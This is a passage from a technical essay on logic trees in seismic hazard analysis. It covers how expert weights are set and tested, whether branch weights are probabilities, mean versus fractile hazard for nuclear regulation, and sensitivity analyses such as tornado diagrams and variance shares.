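Delavaud and colleagues advise against using even the milder LLH weights directly. Each model is scored separately, and scaling the scores to add up to one does not make the models mutually exclusive or exhaustive. Scherbaum (2010) adds in *Uncertainties in Seismic Hazard Analysis, High-Dimensional Visualization and Information Theory* that analysts usually treat the models as a list of names, which makes it easy to give inconsistent weights to models that predict similar shaking. He proposes first placing the models on a Sammon's map to show their overlap.

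### How SHARE combined experts and data

The SHARE team asked its six experts to work separately, without seeing the test results. They had five weeks to weight the models for each type of region, and could give different weights for different frequencies, magnitudes and distances. The organisers did not tell them how to choose the weights, but asked them to explain their reasons.

The experts set the weights in quite different ways. For active regions, some kept as few as three models and others as many as ten, with small weights on those they liked least. Most used the same weights at all magnitudes and distances, partly to avoid sudden jumps in the results. Many wanted more guidance, including on what the weights represented.

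The team then compared the experts' choices with the test results. It kept models that did well on both, rejected those that did badly on both and discussed the rest. The table shows the four models the team kept for active regions and one it dropped, all named after their developers. The LLH weights are calculated for only the four final models.

| Model | Chosen by | Rank in Europe (of 14) | Rank elsewhere (of 14) | LLH weight, Europe | LLH weight, elsewhere | Final weight |
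|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkar and Bommer | All six experts | 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Cauzzi and Faccioli | A majority | 2 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Chiou and Youngs | No majority | 7 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Zhao and others | A majority | 6 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Boore and Atkinson | All six experts | 11 | 3 | – | – | 0 |

The final weights, which apply to shaking periods up to three seconds, vary much more than the LLH weights. The data helped the team choose the models, but most of the difference between the models' weights came from judgment.

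All six experts chose Boore and Atkinson's model, and this choice conflicted with the data more than any other. Neither that model nor the Italian model that came first in Europe made the final list. The experts generally preferred models based on large international data sets, because a model based on a small one can reflect the peculiarities of a few earthquakes rather than a general pattern.

For subduction zones, the only model that all six experts chose ranked last of the six tested, although it did fairly well at short periods. The test used only 65 recordings from Greece, all from one type of earthquake, so the team had reason not to rely on it too heavily. The team gave a weight of 0.4 to the one model that both the test and most of the experts supported, and 0.2 each to two of the experts' other choices and the model that ranked first in the test. No suitable data were available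 for stable regions, so the choice there depended on judgment alone.

The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's site for research results, says that SHARE's procedure closely follows the requirements for a SSHAC Level 3 study. This seems to overstate the similarity, because the SHARE experts set their weights alone and discussed them only afterwards, whereas a Level 3 team debates the models first. Working alone had the advantage of showing how much the experts disagreed before they could influence each other.

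### Testing the experts

None of these methods tests how well the experts judge uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one that does, using questions whose answers the analysts know and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

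The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, analysts measure how far the observed shares sᵢ are from the expected shares pᵢ:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, and analysts compare D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts answer ten questions each:

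| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

Half of the correct answers fall outside Expert 2's ranges, when only one in ten should. Cooke's method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if Expert 2's information score is twice Expert 1's and there is no cutoff, Expert 1 gets 96% of the weight. If Expert 1 puts 0.7 on a branch and Expert 2 puts 0.2 on it, the combined weight is 0.68, compared with 0.45 if the experts are weighted equally.

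This fits most naturally into a Level 4 study, where the SSHAC guidelines allow the facilitator to depart from equal weights. A Level 3 team agrees on one set of weights, so there are no individual weights to combine. The NRC also objects to methods that assume experts arrive able to answer the questions. In a SSHAC study, they are supposed to learn from the data and from each other before answering.

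Another difficulty is that analysts could test experts on unpublished recordings of moderate earthquakes, but not on the rate of large earthquakes on a quiet fault over 10,000 years, because nobody knows the true rate. An expert who does well on the recordings may not estimate the rate well. Ten questions are also very few to support such a lopsided result. If two of the answers below Expert 2's range had fallen in the upper half instead, the calibration score would have risen from 0.014 to about 0.3.

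## Are branch weights probabilities?

Each of these methods assigns weights that sum to one to the models at a node, and analysts use the weights to average the hazard curves. Whether the average means anything depends on what the weights represent. A weight could be the probability that a branch is right, or a rating of how good the model is compared with its rivals. OpenQuake's documentation allows either reading and describes the debate, which began in 2005, as still intense.

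If the weights are probabilities, the mean hazard follows from the law of total probability:

P(E) = Σₖ P(E | Hₖ) P(Hₖ)

E is the event that next year's shaking exceeds a given level, Hₖ is the hypothesis that path k is right, and P(Hₖ) is the weight of that path. For rare shaking, P(E | Hₖ) is almost the same as the path's annual frequency of exceedance. Multiplying P(E | Hₖ) by P(Hₖ) and summing over all paths gives the mean, which is the chance of exceedance after allowing for all the analysts' uncertainty. An owner needs this number to calculate an expected loss. If the weights are ratings of merit, they don't provide a value for P(Hₖ), and the mean is only an average that favours the models the experts like.

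### What the choice changes

In the nine-path example, the mean frequency of exceeding 0.3 g is 0.00078 a year and the median is 0.0004. Suppose a hypothetical plant would suffer $2 billion of damage from any shaking above 0.3 g, and its owner could prevent the damage by strengthening the plant for $1 million a year. The expected loss is about $1.6 million a year using the mean and $0.8 million using the median, so the strengthening is worth its cost only if the owner uses the mean.

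Designers usually start from a frequency and look up the shaking. Suppose the rules ask for the shaking that the site exceeds once in 2,000 years, and that doubling the level of shaking cuts the frequency to a quarter on every path. The nine paths then give these results:

| Summary of the paths | Annual frequency of exceeding 0.3 g | Shaking exceeded once in 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0004 | 0.27 g |
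| Mean hazard | 0.00078 | 0.38 g |
| 85th percentile | 0.0012 | 0.46 g |

Bommer and Scherbaum argue that, because the rules fix the return period and leave the shaking uncertain, it may be more rational to find the shaking at that return period on each path and average those values. Here the average is 0.32 g, which lies between the values from the median and mean hazard. It is always lower than the value from the mean hazard when, as here, the frequency falls faster than the shaking rises. If the weights are probabilities, the average is the best guess of the shaking level on the true curve, but a plant designed for 0.32 g would face stronger shaking about once in 1,500 years instead of the required once in 2,000.

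### The case for the mean

In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argue that the mean is always preferable to a fractile when a decision needs a single summary of the hazard. They say using the mean is consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

The connection with cost-benefit analysis comes from how engineers calculate the yearly frequency of failure:

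failure frequency = ∫ λ(a) F′(a) da

Here λ(a) is the hazard curve, F(a) is the chance that the structure fails when the shaking reaches a, and F′(a) is the rate at which that chance rises with a. The formula is linear in λ(a), so if the structure's strength does not depend on which path is right, calculating the failure frequency on every path and averaging the results gives the same answer as putting the mean hazard curve in once. Using the median curve, or any other fractile chosen in advance, does not in general give the average failure frequency.

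Musson (2005) takes the same side in *Against fractiles*. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva (2015) say this camp holds that percentiles discard the probabilities and that the mean hazard is the hazard.

One practical reason to agree is that means can be added, while fractiles generally cannot. Suppose two faults each produce shaking above a given level at a rate of either 0.001 per year (weight 0.8) or 0.010 per year (weight 0.2). The 85th percentile for each fault is 0.010, but if the two uncertainties are independent, the 85th percentile for both faults together is 0.011, not 0.020. The mean is 0.0028 for each fault and 0.0056 for the pair. An analyst can therefore total the risk from several faults, or from a fleet of power plants, using only the means.

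*Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies' review of the original SSHAC report, argues that fractiles have another problem: all of them, including the median, depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of how to describe the earthquakes. A modeller can treat them as random within a zone, or as coming from faults whose positions are unknown. The mean is about the same either way, but the fractiles differ.

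The earlier example of a hidden fault shows how large the difference can be. If large earthquakes can start anywhere in the zone, the model has one curve, and the mean and median frequencies of a large earthquake starting within 20 km of the site are both 1 in 400,000 a year. If instead all the large earthquakes start at one unknown place, equally likely to be anywhere in the zone, there is about a 1.3% chance that this place is within 20 km of the site. In that case the frequency is 1 in 5,000 a year, and otherwise it is zero. The mean is still 1 in 400,000, but the median and 95th percentile are both zero, even though nobody has learned anything new about the site.

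This seems to be the strongest objection to basing a decision on fractiles. An owner who wanted a lower median could get one by asking for a more detailed model of undiscovered faults.

### The case for a chosen fractile

Abrahamson and Bommer (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question using the mean hazard and favour choosing a fractile instead. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, says the usual choice is the 85th or 90th percentile.

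A fractile makes the level of confidence explicit as a percentile, whereas the percentile of the mean depends on the amount of uncertainty. If the logarithm of the frequency is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean is at the 69th percentile when σ is 1, the 84th when it is 2 and the 93rd when it is 3. With σ = 3, the mean is 90 times the median. Uncertainty usually grows as the shaking gets rarer, so an engineer who follows the mean curve down to very low frequencies unintentionally becomes steadily more cautious.

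The mean also depends heavily on a few pessimistic branches, as in the nine-path example. If the experts chose those branches' weights casually, the mean is correspondingly unreliable, while the median is almost unaffected.

Both points are fair, but neither shows that the mean is the wrong input to an expected loss. If there is a 6% chance that the highest path is right, the owner should worry about it in proportion to the damage. The problem arises when experts assign the 0.06 out of politeness towards a colleague's model, and the remedy is to set the weight properly.

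Veneziano (1995) gives a better reason to look beyond the mean, and the National Academies panel accepts it. The mean is the right basis for a decision if it will stay the same over the life of the project. But new research may change it, and a rise costs the owner more than a fall saves. For example, suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.001 a year for shaking above 0.3 g, and the site complies with a mean of 0.00078. Later research will show which of the three ground-motion models is right, and the mean will become 0.00023 under model A, 0.00069 under model B or 0.0023 under model C. Model C has a 20% chance of being right, and the plant would then exceed the limit and need a retrofit. If a retrofit costs $500 million, its expected cost is $100 million, so it is worth spending $60 million on extra strength at the start even though the plant already complies.

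The relevant uncertainty in this argument is the part that research might resolve during the plant's life, which may be much less than the full spread of the tree. If nobody can tell the three models apart for a century, the owner can ignore the chance of a retrofit. The panel did not recommend forecasting how the mean will change, because that would be even more work than a SSHAC study. As a rough substitute, it proposed showing the mean hazard according to each expert. That is possible in a Level 4 study, but a Level 3 team produces only one set of weights.

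### Ratings of merit do not add up

Fractiles are found by adding up branch weights, and the total is a level of confidence only if the weights are probabilities. Defenders of fractiles sometimes rely on the idea that weights are ratings of merit, but that idea does not support their case.

Ground-motion models A, B and C in the nine-path example have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these weights and scaling them to sum to one gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, after rounding. The models keep the same ranking, but the mean falls from 0.00078 to 0.00056, the median from 0.0004 to 0.0003 and the 85th percentile from 0.0012 to 0.0010. If the experts meant the weights only as a ranking, there would be no way to choose between the two sets of results.

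Scherbaum and Kuehn (2011) argue in *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities: Summing Up to One Is Not Enough* that analysts have to treat branch weights as probabilities from the beginning, whatever their philosophy of probability. Probabilities obey other rules besides summing to one, including that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive models is right is the sum of their separate probabilities. Merit scores don't add in this way, since two models that each score 4 out of 10 do not together make a model that scores 8.

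They also show that scaled scores come out closer to equal as the number of models grows. If twenty models all score 7 out of 10, giving one of them full marks raises its weight only from 0.05 to 0.07. An expert who thought this model almost certainly right could not express that on the scale.

This shows what weights must be for the results to mean anything, but not that the weights in a given study meet that requirement. If the experts rated the branches out of ten, rescaling the ratings and calling them probabilities does not make them probabilities. A user of the study therefore needs to know what question the experts answered.

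### The best model in the set

No ground-motion model is exactly true, so even an expert who thinks carefully in probabilities may be unable to say how likely one is to be true. Scherbaum and Kuehn, quoted by Zanetti, define a weight as a degree of belief that the model is "the one that should be used". Musson defines it as the probability that the model is the best of those considered, which also avoids calling any model true. Exactly one model must be the best, so under his definition the branches are automatically exclusive and exhaustive. This is a neat reply to Bommer and Scherbaum's doubt that real branches can meet those conditions.

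But Musson's interpretation of the weights does not justify averaging the models' results. With his weights, the law of total probability requires the chance of strong shaking given that a model is the best of the set, whereas the hazard calculation gives the chance given that the model is right. These probabilities differ if all the models may be wrong.

In the nine-path example, models A, B and C give chances of 1%, 3% and 10% that an earthquake exceeds 0.3 g. Suppose the true chance could be anything up to 30%. Model C is the closest of the three whenever the true chance is above roughly 6%, so it can be the best model even when the true chance is 20% or 30%. If the true chance averages 15% in the cases where C is best, and the figures for A and B are about right on average, the mean hazard should be 0.0010. The calculated mean of 0.00078 is then too low by about a quarter, even though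 every weight is correct in Musson's sense.

The weighted average works if each model's prediction is close to what the experts would expect if that model were the best available. This is a reasonable assumption when the models are spread fairly evenly across the plausible range, including both ends, but not when they are published models that all fit the same data. An expert can check the assumption for model C by estimating how strong the shaking would probably be if C were the best available, then comparing that estimate with C's prediction.

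"Best" can also mean different things. A model may be the most accurate for magnitude 5 earthquakes and the least accurate for magnitude 7. In SHARE's tests, different models ranked first on the European and worldwide recordings. For a nuclear site, the relevant test would be how accurately a model predicts rare, strong shaking there, which is the hardest to judge.

### What it means for a scaled branch to be true

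The branches of a backbone model are scaled versions of one model, not rival theories. In the earlier example, the three branches multiplied the median shaking by 0.60, 1.00 and 1.68, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The weight of 1/6 on the last branch can't be the probability that shaking in the region is exactly 1.68 times the backbone's prediction, because the probability of any exact value is zero.

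The Gaussian rule places the branches to match the mean and variance of the whole distribution, so they are only a tool for computing an integral. The upper branch does not quite represent the top sixth of the distribution, which here means every multiplier above about 1.34. On the logarithmic scale, the average of that top sixth is at a multiplier of about 1.57, while the branch is at 1.68.

So the continuous distribution represents the experts' belief, and it is an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown quantity. The mean hazard approximates the average over that distribution. It does not require any branch to be true, or the best, or the one that should be used. This is an advantage of backbones over lists of published models, provided the experts have good reasons for the width of the distribution.

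The fractiles need more care, because those of a small tree can be a poor guide to what the experts believe. Between the 80th and 85th percentiles, the multiplier jumps from 1.00 to 1.68 with the three branches, but rises only from 1.29 to 1.36 with the continuous distribution. In a full study, the many combinations with other nodes smooth out such jumps.

### One coin or many

Marzocchi and colleagues use coins to argue that the mean hazard is not the hazard. Tim has two biased coins, which come up heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Someone picks Tim or Tom at random, and he picks one of his coins at random. The chance of heads is:

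¼ × (0.4 + 0.3) + ⅙ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.54

If someone picks a coin anew before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But a seismic hazard study is about one place, where the same unknown description applies every year, so it is like picking one coin at the start and tossing it repeatedly. The long-run frequency of heads is then 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin, and not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true long-run frequency, because it will almost never match the branch that should be used.

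That is correct, but it is not a reason to avoid using the mean in decisions. Someone betting on the next toss should still treat the chance of heads as 0.54, whichever game it is. The games differ when several outcomes depend on the same unknown coin. The chance of two heads in a row is 29% with a new coin each time and 33% with the same coin, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin is one of Tom's. Similarly, for an owner of many plants that share one ground-motion model, the mean gives the right expected number of exceedances but understates the chance of a very large number of them.

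Marzocchi and colleagues also call the two ways of reporting a logic tree irreconcilable, on the grounds that percentiles make no sense in an ordinary probability tree. This seems too strong. Someone playing with one coin can think that each of Tim's coins has a one-in-four chance of being the coin in play, say there is an even chance that its long-run frequency is 0.4 or lower, and bet on the next toss at 0.54. The same weights give both the percentiles, which describe the unknown frequency, and the mean, which is the probability of the next event.

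A footnote in the SSHAC report expresses roughly the view that it makes sense to have probabilities over unknown frequencies. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2017) develops this view further. Marzocchi and Jordan argue that the mean hazard can't be adequately interpreted by either a strict subjectivist, who treats every probability as epistemic, or a strict frequentist, who treats every probability as aleatory. They instead define aleatory variability by a sequence of observations whose order makes no difference to what we think of them, such as whether the shaking at one site exceeds a given level in each of many years. Epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about the frequency in that sequence.

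### Treating the branches as a sample

Models that do not cover every possibility may still be a sample of the possibilities. In what Marzocchi and colleagues call ensemble modelling, the analyst treats the branches, or a set of separate hazard models, as a sample from an unknown parent distribution and uses them to infer that distribution. The logic tree is then a convenient way to produce the sample.

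At each level of shaking, they take the weighted mean m and variance v of the branches' exceedance probabilities and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

m = α/(α + β)

v = αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]

Solving for α and β gives a smooth distribution with the same mean and variance as the branches. For the nine-path example, α is about 0.65 and β about 827. The mean stays at 0.00078, the median becomes 0.00043, and the 85th percentile rises from 0.0012 to 0.0016. The fitted distribution has about 1.6% of its probability above 0.004, the highest frequency on the tree.

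The method differs from an ordinary logic tree mainly in allowing the true value to lie outside the range of the branches. Marzocchi and colleagues tried it on two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna, with five models of earthquake rates and three ground-motion models. With 15 branches, they give a probability of 0.13 that the true value is below the lowest branch or above the highest.

We would expect that figure if the 15 branches were independent draws from the parent distribution. With n draws, the chance that the next one is outside the range is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.125 for 15. But the branches are not independent, because they combine each of five models with each of three ground-motion models. If all three ground-motion models predict too little shaking, all 15 branches are too low. The chance that the true value is outside the range could therefore be much larger than 0.13.

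Marzocchi and colleagues require the models to be an unbiased sample of the epistemic uncertainty, with weights that account for correlation between the models. Most trees seem unable to meet this requirement, because teams choose from existing models and remove those they find indefensible, rather than drawing at random from all the models competent seismologists might build. NGA-East's team went further and deliberately spread its models over a map. A spread produced this way may be a sensible judgment of what is possible, but its width reflects the team's decisions, so the usual sampling theory does not apply.

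Their results for California show that the choice of distribution can depend on where the branches come from. They used 7,200 values from UCERF3's logic tree for each of two places. In Los Angeles, the Beta distribution fits the values very well. In Redding, in northern California, the values form two humps. The analyst can keep both humps if further models would be unlikely to fall between them, or fit a single Beta distribution across the gap if the models only represent two extremes.

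The values alone are not enough to tell which is right. If the humps came from a node where a fault is either active or inactive, the gap between them would be real, because a fault cannot be half active. If they came from a low and a high value of a slip rate, the gap would only reflect which values were given branches, because the true rate could be anywhere in between. Marzocchi and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective, but consider it less subjective than reporting the mean alone. They also say that the mean represents the distribution no better than the median or the mode. That is true for describing the distribution, but calculating an expected loss requires the mean.

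### Testing the whole distribution

The best argument for the ensemble view is that it allows a fairer test of a hazard study. Testing the mean alone can lead analysts to reject a reliable study. In the coin game, 70 heads in 100 tosses of one coin would be strong evidence against a 0.54 chance of heads, since that chance would produce so many heads in only about one in a thousand sets of 100 tosses. But two of the five coins come up heads 70% of the time, so the result is no evidence against the description of the game.

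A test of the whole distribution asks whether the observed count would be surprising after allowing for uncertainty about the frequency. Take a level of shaking weak enough to have a mean frequency of 0.02 a year, so that the expected number of exceedances in 100 years is two. Suppose the record has six. If the frequency were exactly 0.02, the chance of six or more would be 1.7%, and an analyst using the common 5% threshold would reject the study. Now suppose the study's uncertainty about the frequency follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation is as large as its mean. The chance of six or more exceedances is then:

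(2/3)⁶ = 8.8%

The study survives. It would take eight exceedances to reject it.

If a study fails such a test, the truth is probably outside the range the experts thought possible. Marzocchi and colleagues call this an ontological error, to distinguish it from the epistemic uncertainty the experts acknowledged. The test could reveal a missing fault, which the spread of the branches cannot do.

This test makes uncertain studies harder to reject, so a team could protect a poor study by widening its distribution. The test also works only where exceedances are frequent enough to count. In the nine-path example, the expected number of exceedances of 0.3 g at the site is 0.08 per century, so a century without any would not support the study and would be little evidence against any reasonable alternative.

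### Giving up exact weights

Zanetti thinks experts lack the evidence for exact weights. He cites the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who ask why someone who struggles to put an exact probability on an event should find it easier to put exact weights on estimates of that probability. He prefers that experts rank ranges of frequencies by how confident they are in them. When more is at stake, a decision maker would then use a wider range that the experts are more confident in.

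Zanetti's example is the Italian hazard model MPS19, which uses eleven models of earthquake rates. Their weighted average is about 5.7 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4.5. The two models the experts rated highest give about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti says the panel's confidence is split between values close to these two, and the average does not show this split. On his account, the panel does not believe that the rate is between them, at 5.4.

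As in the Redding problem, two good models with different answers are not evidence against the values in between, unless there is a physical reason for a gap. Zanetti could reply that his ranking records what the experts believe, whether or not they should believe it. But if the experts have no view on the gap, a ranking with two separate peaks implies knowledge they don't have, which is the same objection he makes to exact weights.

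He also wants experts to judge the final estimate directly, because they may find a model plausible but still doubt its result for a particular quantity. This could catch errors that nobody notices in the separate nodes, but it conflicts with the NRC's advice to hide the absolute hazard from experts while they set the weights. Few experts can soundly judge the shaking that a site exceeds once in 10,000 years without building it up from the sources and the ground motion.

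A set of frequencies still needs a decision rule. One rule Zanetti mentions is to choose the option whose worst outcome across the set is least bad. If the set runs from the lowest to the highest of the nine paths, the owner in the earlier example would plan for 0.004 exceedances a year and an expected loss of $8 million. If it stops at 0.0012, the expected loss is $2.4 million. The decision depends on where the set ends, which may be no easier to justify than a weight. The method is still a useful check, because if every frequency the experts take seriously leads to the same decision, the exact weights do not matter.

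In *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023) keep the weights and look for a better definition of them. They reject probability as a count of equally likely cases and as a long-run frequency. They recommend combining two other meanings, the shared belief of a group of experts and the propensity of a physical system to produce an outcome. Shared belief is close to what a SSHAC Level 3 team already aims for. Propensity is harder to apply because, although a fault may have a physical tendency to rupture, a ground-motion equation has no tendency to be correct.

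In one study of a site in Tehran, different ways of selecting and weighting ground-motion models changed the calculated shaking by up to 50% for common types of building. Because both the models and the weights varied, the 50% does not measure the effect of the weights alone.

### Which summary US nuclear rules use

The NRC has used both the median and the mean. Its 1997 Regulatory Guide 1.165 set the design earthquake for new plants using a median frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The SSHAC report of the same year said the median was sometimes preferred for its stability. The two large studies of the 1980s had differed much more in their means than in their medians, so a rule based on the median gave similar results whichever study a company used.

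Regulatory Guide 1.208 replaced this approach in 2007 with one based on the mean. It takes the level of shaking with a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and multiplies it by a design factor that depends on the slope of the hazard curve. The factor is meant to limit how often important structures begin to deform significantly and permanently to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Calculating the frequency of damage requires integrating over the hazard curve, and the mean is the right input for that calculation. The NRC's 1986 safety goals had already adopted mean estimates for comparing the risk from plants with the agency's numerical objectives.

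Engineering in general has also moved to the mean hazard. Zanetti quotes a 2021 textbook by Baker, Bradley and Stafford that calls it "the nearly universal choice" for summarising results. The median's stability was convenient when two studies disagreed, but it came from ignoring how high the upper branches were, and much of the disagreement was about those branches.

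## Finding the branches that matter most

A few nodes usually account for most of the mean hazard and most of the spread around it. Identifying them lets a team focus on them, and the NRC guidelines recommend looking for them throughout a study. Before the first workshop, the leaders can run exploratory calculations, because experts are usually eager to discuss data but often need steering towards the data that affect the hazard. Once the team has a preliminary model, the hazard analyst tests all of its branches and weights. *Logic Trees, Sensitivity Analyses, and Data Reduction in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment* (Rabinowitz, Steinberg and Leonard, 1998) also advises running a sensitivity analysis before building the logic tree.

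### Which earthquakes cause the hazard

The simplest chart plots each source's mean hazard curve next to the total. In Baker's two-fault example, Fault A accounts for 77% of the frequency at 0.38 g but less than half beyond about 1.5 g, so which fault deserves more study depends on how strong the shaking must be to threaten the structure.

A source's share of the mean hazard doesn't measure how well geologists understand it. Suppose a well-studied fault causes shaking above some level 0.0005 times a year on every path through the logic tree. A second fault has a 10% chance of being active, and if active it would cause such shaking 0.0020 times a year. The mean is 0.0007 times a year, and the well-studied fault contributes 71% of it. All of the uncertainty comes from the second fault, so geologists would learn more by digging a trench there.

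Deaggregation divides the total by magnitude and distance. Take the earlier source that produces magnitude 5 earthquakes 10 km from the site 0.02 times a year, and add a fault 30 km away that produces a magnitude 7 earthquake once in 500 years. If 20% of the larger earthquakes exceed 0.3 g and 2% exceed 0.6 g, the annual frequencies are:

| Level of shaking | From magnitude 5 | From magnitude 7 | Share from magnitude 7 |
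|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 40% |
| 0.6 g | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 67% |

Analysts sometimes summarise a deaggregation by its average, which can mislead. The average magnitude at 0.3 g is 5.8, but neither source produces an earthquake of that size.

The result also depends on how fast the structure vibrates. Large earthquakes produce more slow vibrations, which fade less with distance than fast ones. At a site a few hundred kilometres from New Madrid, the New Madrid branches might matter a great deal for a tall building that sways slowly and hardly at all for stiff equipment. The NRC suggests comparing deaggregations at several vibration periods and annual frequencies.

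### Fixing one branch at a time

To see the effect of a modelling choice, an analyst fixes one branch and averages over everything else. The nine-path example, with its three earthquake rates and three ground-motion models, gives these results:

| Fixed branch | Mean frequency of exceeding 0.3 g |
|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00023 |
| Model B | 0.00069 |
| Model C | 0.0023 |
| 0.01 earthquakes a year | 0.00034 |
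| 0.02 earthquakes a year | 0.00068 |
| 0.04 earthquakes a year | 0.0014 |

The choice of ground-motion model changes the mean by a factor of 10, and the choice of rate by a factor of 4.

These figures also show how much an argument over weights matters. If the weights at other nodes stay the same, moving an amount of weight δ from one branch to another changes the mean by:

δ × (mean on the branch that gains weight − mean on the branch that loses it)

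Moving 0.1 of weight from model C to model A changes the mean by 0.1 × (0.00023 − 0.0023) = −0.00021, a fall of 26%. Moving 0.1 of weight from the highest rate to the lowest lowers the mean by only 13%. If experts disagree about whether model C should get a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, they should probably continue discussing it.

Fixing one branch at a time can completely miss an interaction between nodes. Suppose geologists don't know whether a fault reaches the surface east or west of a site, or whether it slopes down to the east or to the west. If it slopes towards the site, it passes underneath and causes strong shaking there 0.003 times a year. If it slopes away, the rate is 0.001. With equal weights on all branches, fixing either the fault's position or its slope direction leaves the mean at 0.002. Each node therefore appears not to matter when tested alone, but fixing both gives a rate of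 either 0.001 or 0.003.

### Tornado diagrams

A tornado diagram compares all the nodes on one chart. The analyst chooses a baseline path, changes one node at a time and draws a bar for each, from the lowest result to the highest. Sorting the bars with the longest at the top gives the chart its funnel shape.

The order of the bars can depend on the baseline. In the nine-path example, with a baseline of model A and 0.02 earthquakes a year, the ground-motion bar runs from 0.0002 to 0.0020 and the rate bar only from 0.0001 to 0.0004. If the baseline uses model C instead, the ground-motion bar is the same but the rate bar runs from 0.0010 to 0.0040, so the rate looks more important. A logarithmic scale keeps the order the same in this example, because the hazard is a product and the bars always span factors of 10 and 4. The order can still change when the hazard comes from several sources, because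 their contributions add.

A baseline can even hide a node's effect altogether. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) adapts the seismic method to calculate how often the mains frequency on Britain's electricity grid would drop too far below its normal 50 cycles a second. One node of the 324-path tree corrects a bias in the simpler of two models of the grid. In the tornado diagram for drops below 49.2 cycles a second, this node has no effect, because the baseline path uses the other model, which needs no correction. Yet Todowede names the same node as the main reason the 90% range spans a factor of 53.

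A long bar may also come from a branch with almost no weight. To show this, the NRC's example tornado diagram marks each branch with a symbol whose size is proportional to its weight.

### Dividing up the variance

A variance calculation uses the whole tree and all its weights, so it needs no baseline. In the nine-path example, the frequency is a rate times a chance, and the two nodes are independent. The variances of their natural logarithms therefore add:

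0.288 (earthquake rate) + 0.798 (ground motion) = 1.086

Ground motion supplies about 73% of the total.

The shares are different for the frequency itself. Statisticians call the share due to one node alone its first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

Sᵢ = Var(E[λ | Xᵢ]) / Var(λ)

Here λ is the frequency of exceedance and Xᵢ is the choice at node i. The numerator is the variance of the average values of λ found by fixing each branch of that node in turn. The first-order index is 65% for ground motion and 17% for the rate. The remaining 17% is interaction, because a high rate adds much more to the frequency under model C than under model A. For the fault that may slope beneath the site, both first-order indices are zero and the interaction is 100%. A total index, which adds a node's interactions to its own share, would show that both nodes matter.

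Variance shares also change with the return period, because a steeper hazard curve magnifies any uncertainty in the median shaking. If k is the steepness of the curve, σs is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the frequency due to the source model, and σμ is that of the logarithm of the median shaking, then:

variance of the log frequency = σs² + k²σμ²

With σs = 0.6 and σμ = 0.3, ground motion accounts for 20% of the variance when k is 1, 50% when k is 2 and 80% when k is 4. Hazard curves usually get steeper as the shaking gets rarer, so ground motion should tend to matter more for nuclear plants than for ordinary buildings. But uncertainty about the source can grow too, for example when the rarest shaking depends on the largest possible magnitude. The NRC illustrates the method with a chart of variance shares at five annual frequencies, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

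The most serious limitation is that a variance share measures only the disagreement the team put on the tree. The inversion method in UCERF3, the California earthquake model, has no rival on the tree, so its share is zero. A node can also have a small share because the experts were overconfident and placed its branches too close together. A team that used the shares to decide where to look for missing models could therefore look in the wrong places.

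### What matters most in California

UCERF3's 1,440 paths become 21,600 when combined with five ground-motion models and three branches that widen each model's range of predictions. Powers and colleagues calculated a hazard curve for every path and recorded its branches. For peak acceleration in downtown Los Angeles with a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years, the most influential node was the one that widens the ground-motion models' range, followed by the one for smoothing earthquakes that occur away from known faults.

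They then ranked the nodes at 40 sites and for four kinds of shaking, from peak acceleration to slow four-second vibrations. The choice of ground-motion model and the widening node both ranked high, while the largest magnitude assumed for earthquakes away from known faults made little difference. They also listed the models of fault slip rates among the most influential choices.

The width of the widening node is one of the most important numbers in the California model and one of the hardest to defend, because the USGS set it with the formula whose factor of 0.4 Douglas considered arbitrary. A sensitivity analysis can identify such a number without improving it.

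In the same analysis, the mean result for Los Angeles changed little between the 2008 and 2014 national models, and by far less than the uncertainty within the 2014 model.

### Trimming the tree

If a node hardly affects the result, an analyst can fix it at one branch and save computing time. In 2012, Porter, Field and Milner tested this in *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree*, using the tree from UCERF3's predecessor. It had 480 paths, or 1,920 when combined with four ground-motion models. They calculated the average yearly repair cost for California's wood-framed houses, which would cost $1.6 trillion to replace. The results ranged from $0.64 billion to $2.05 billion, with a weighted average of $1.21 billion.

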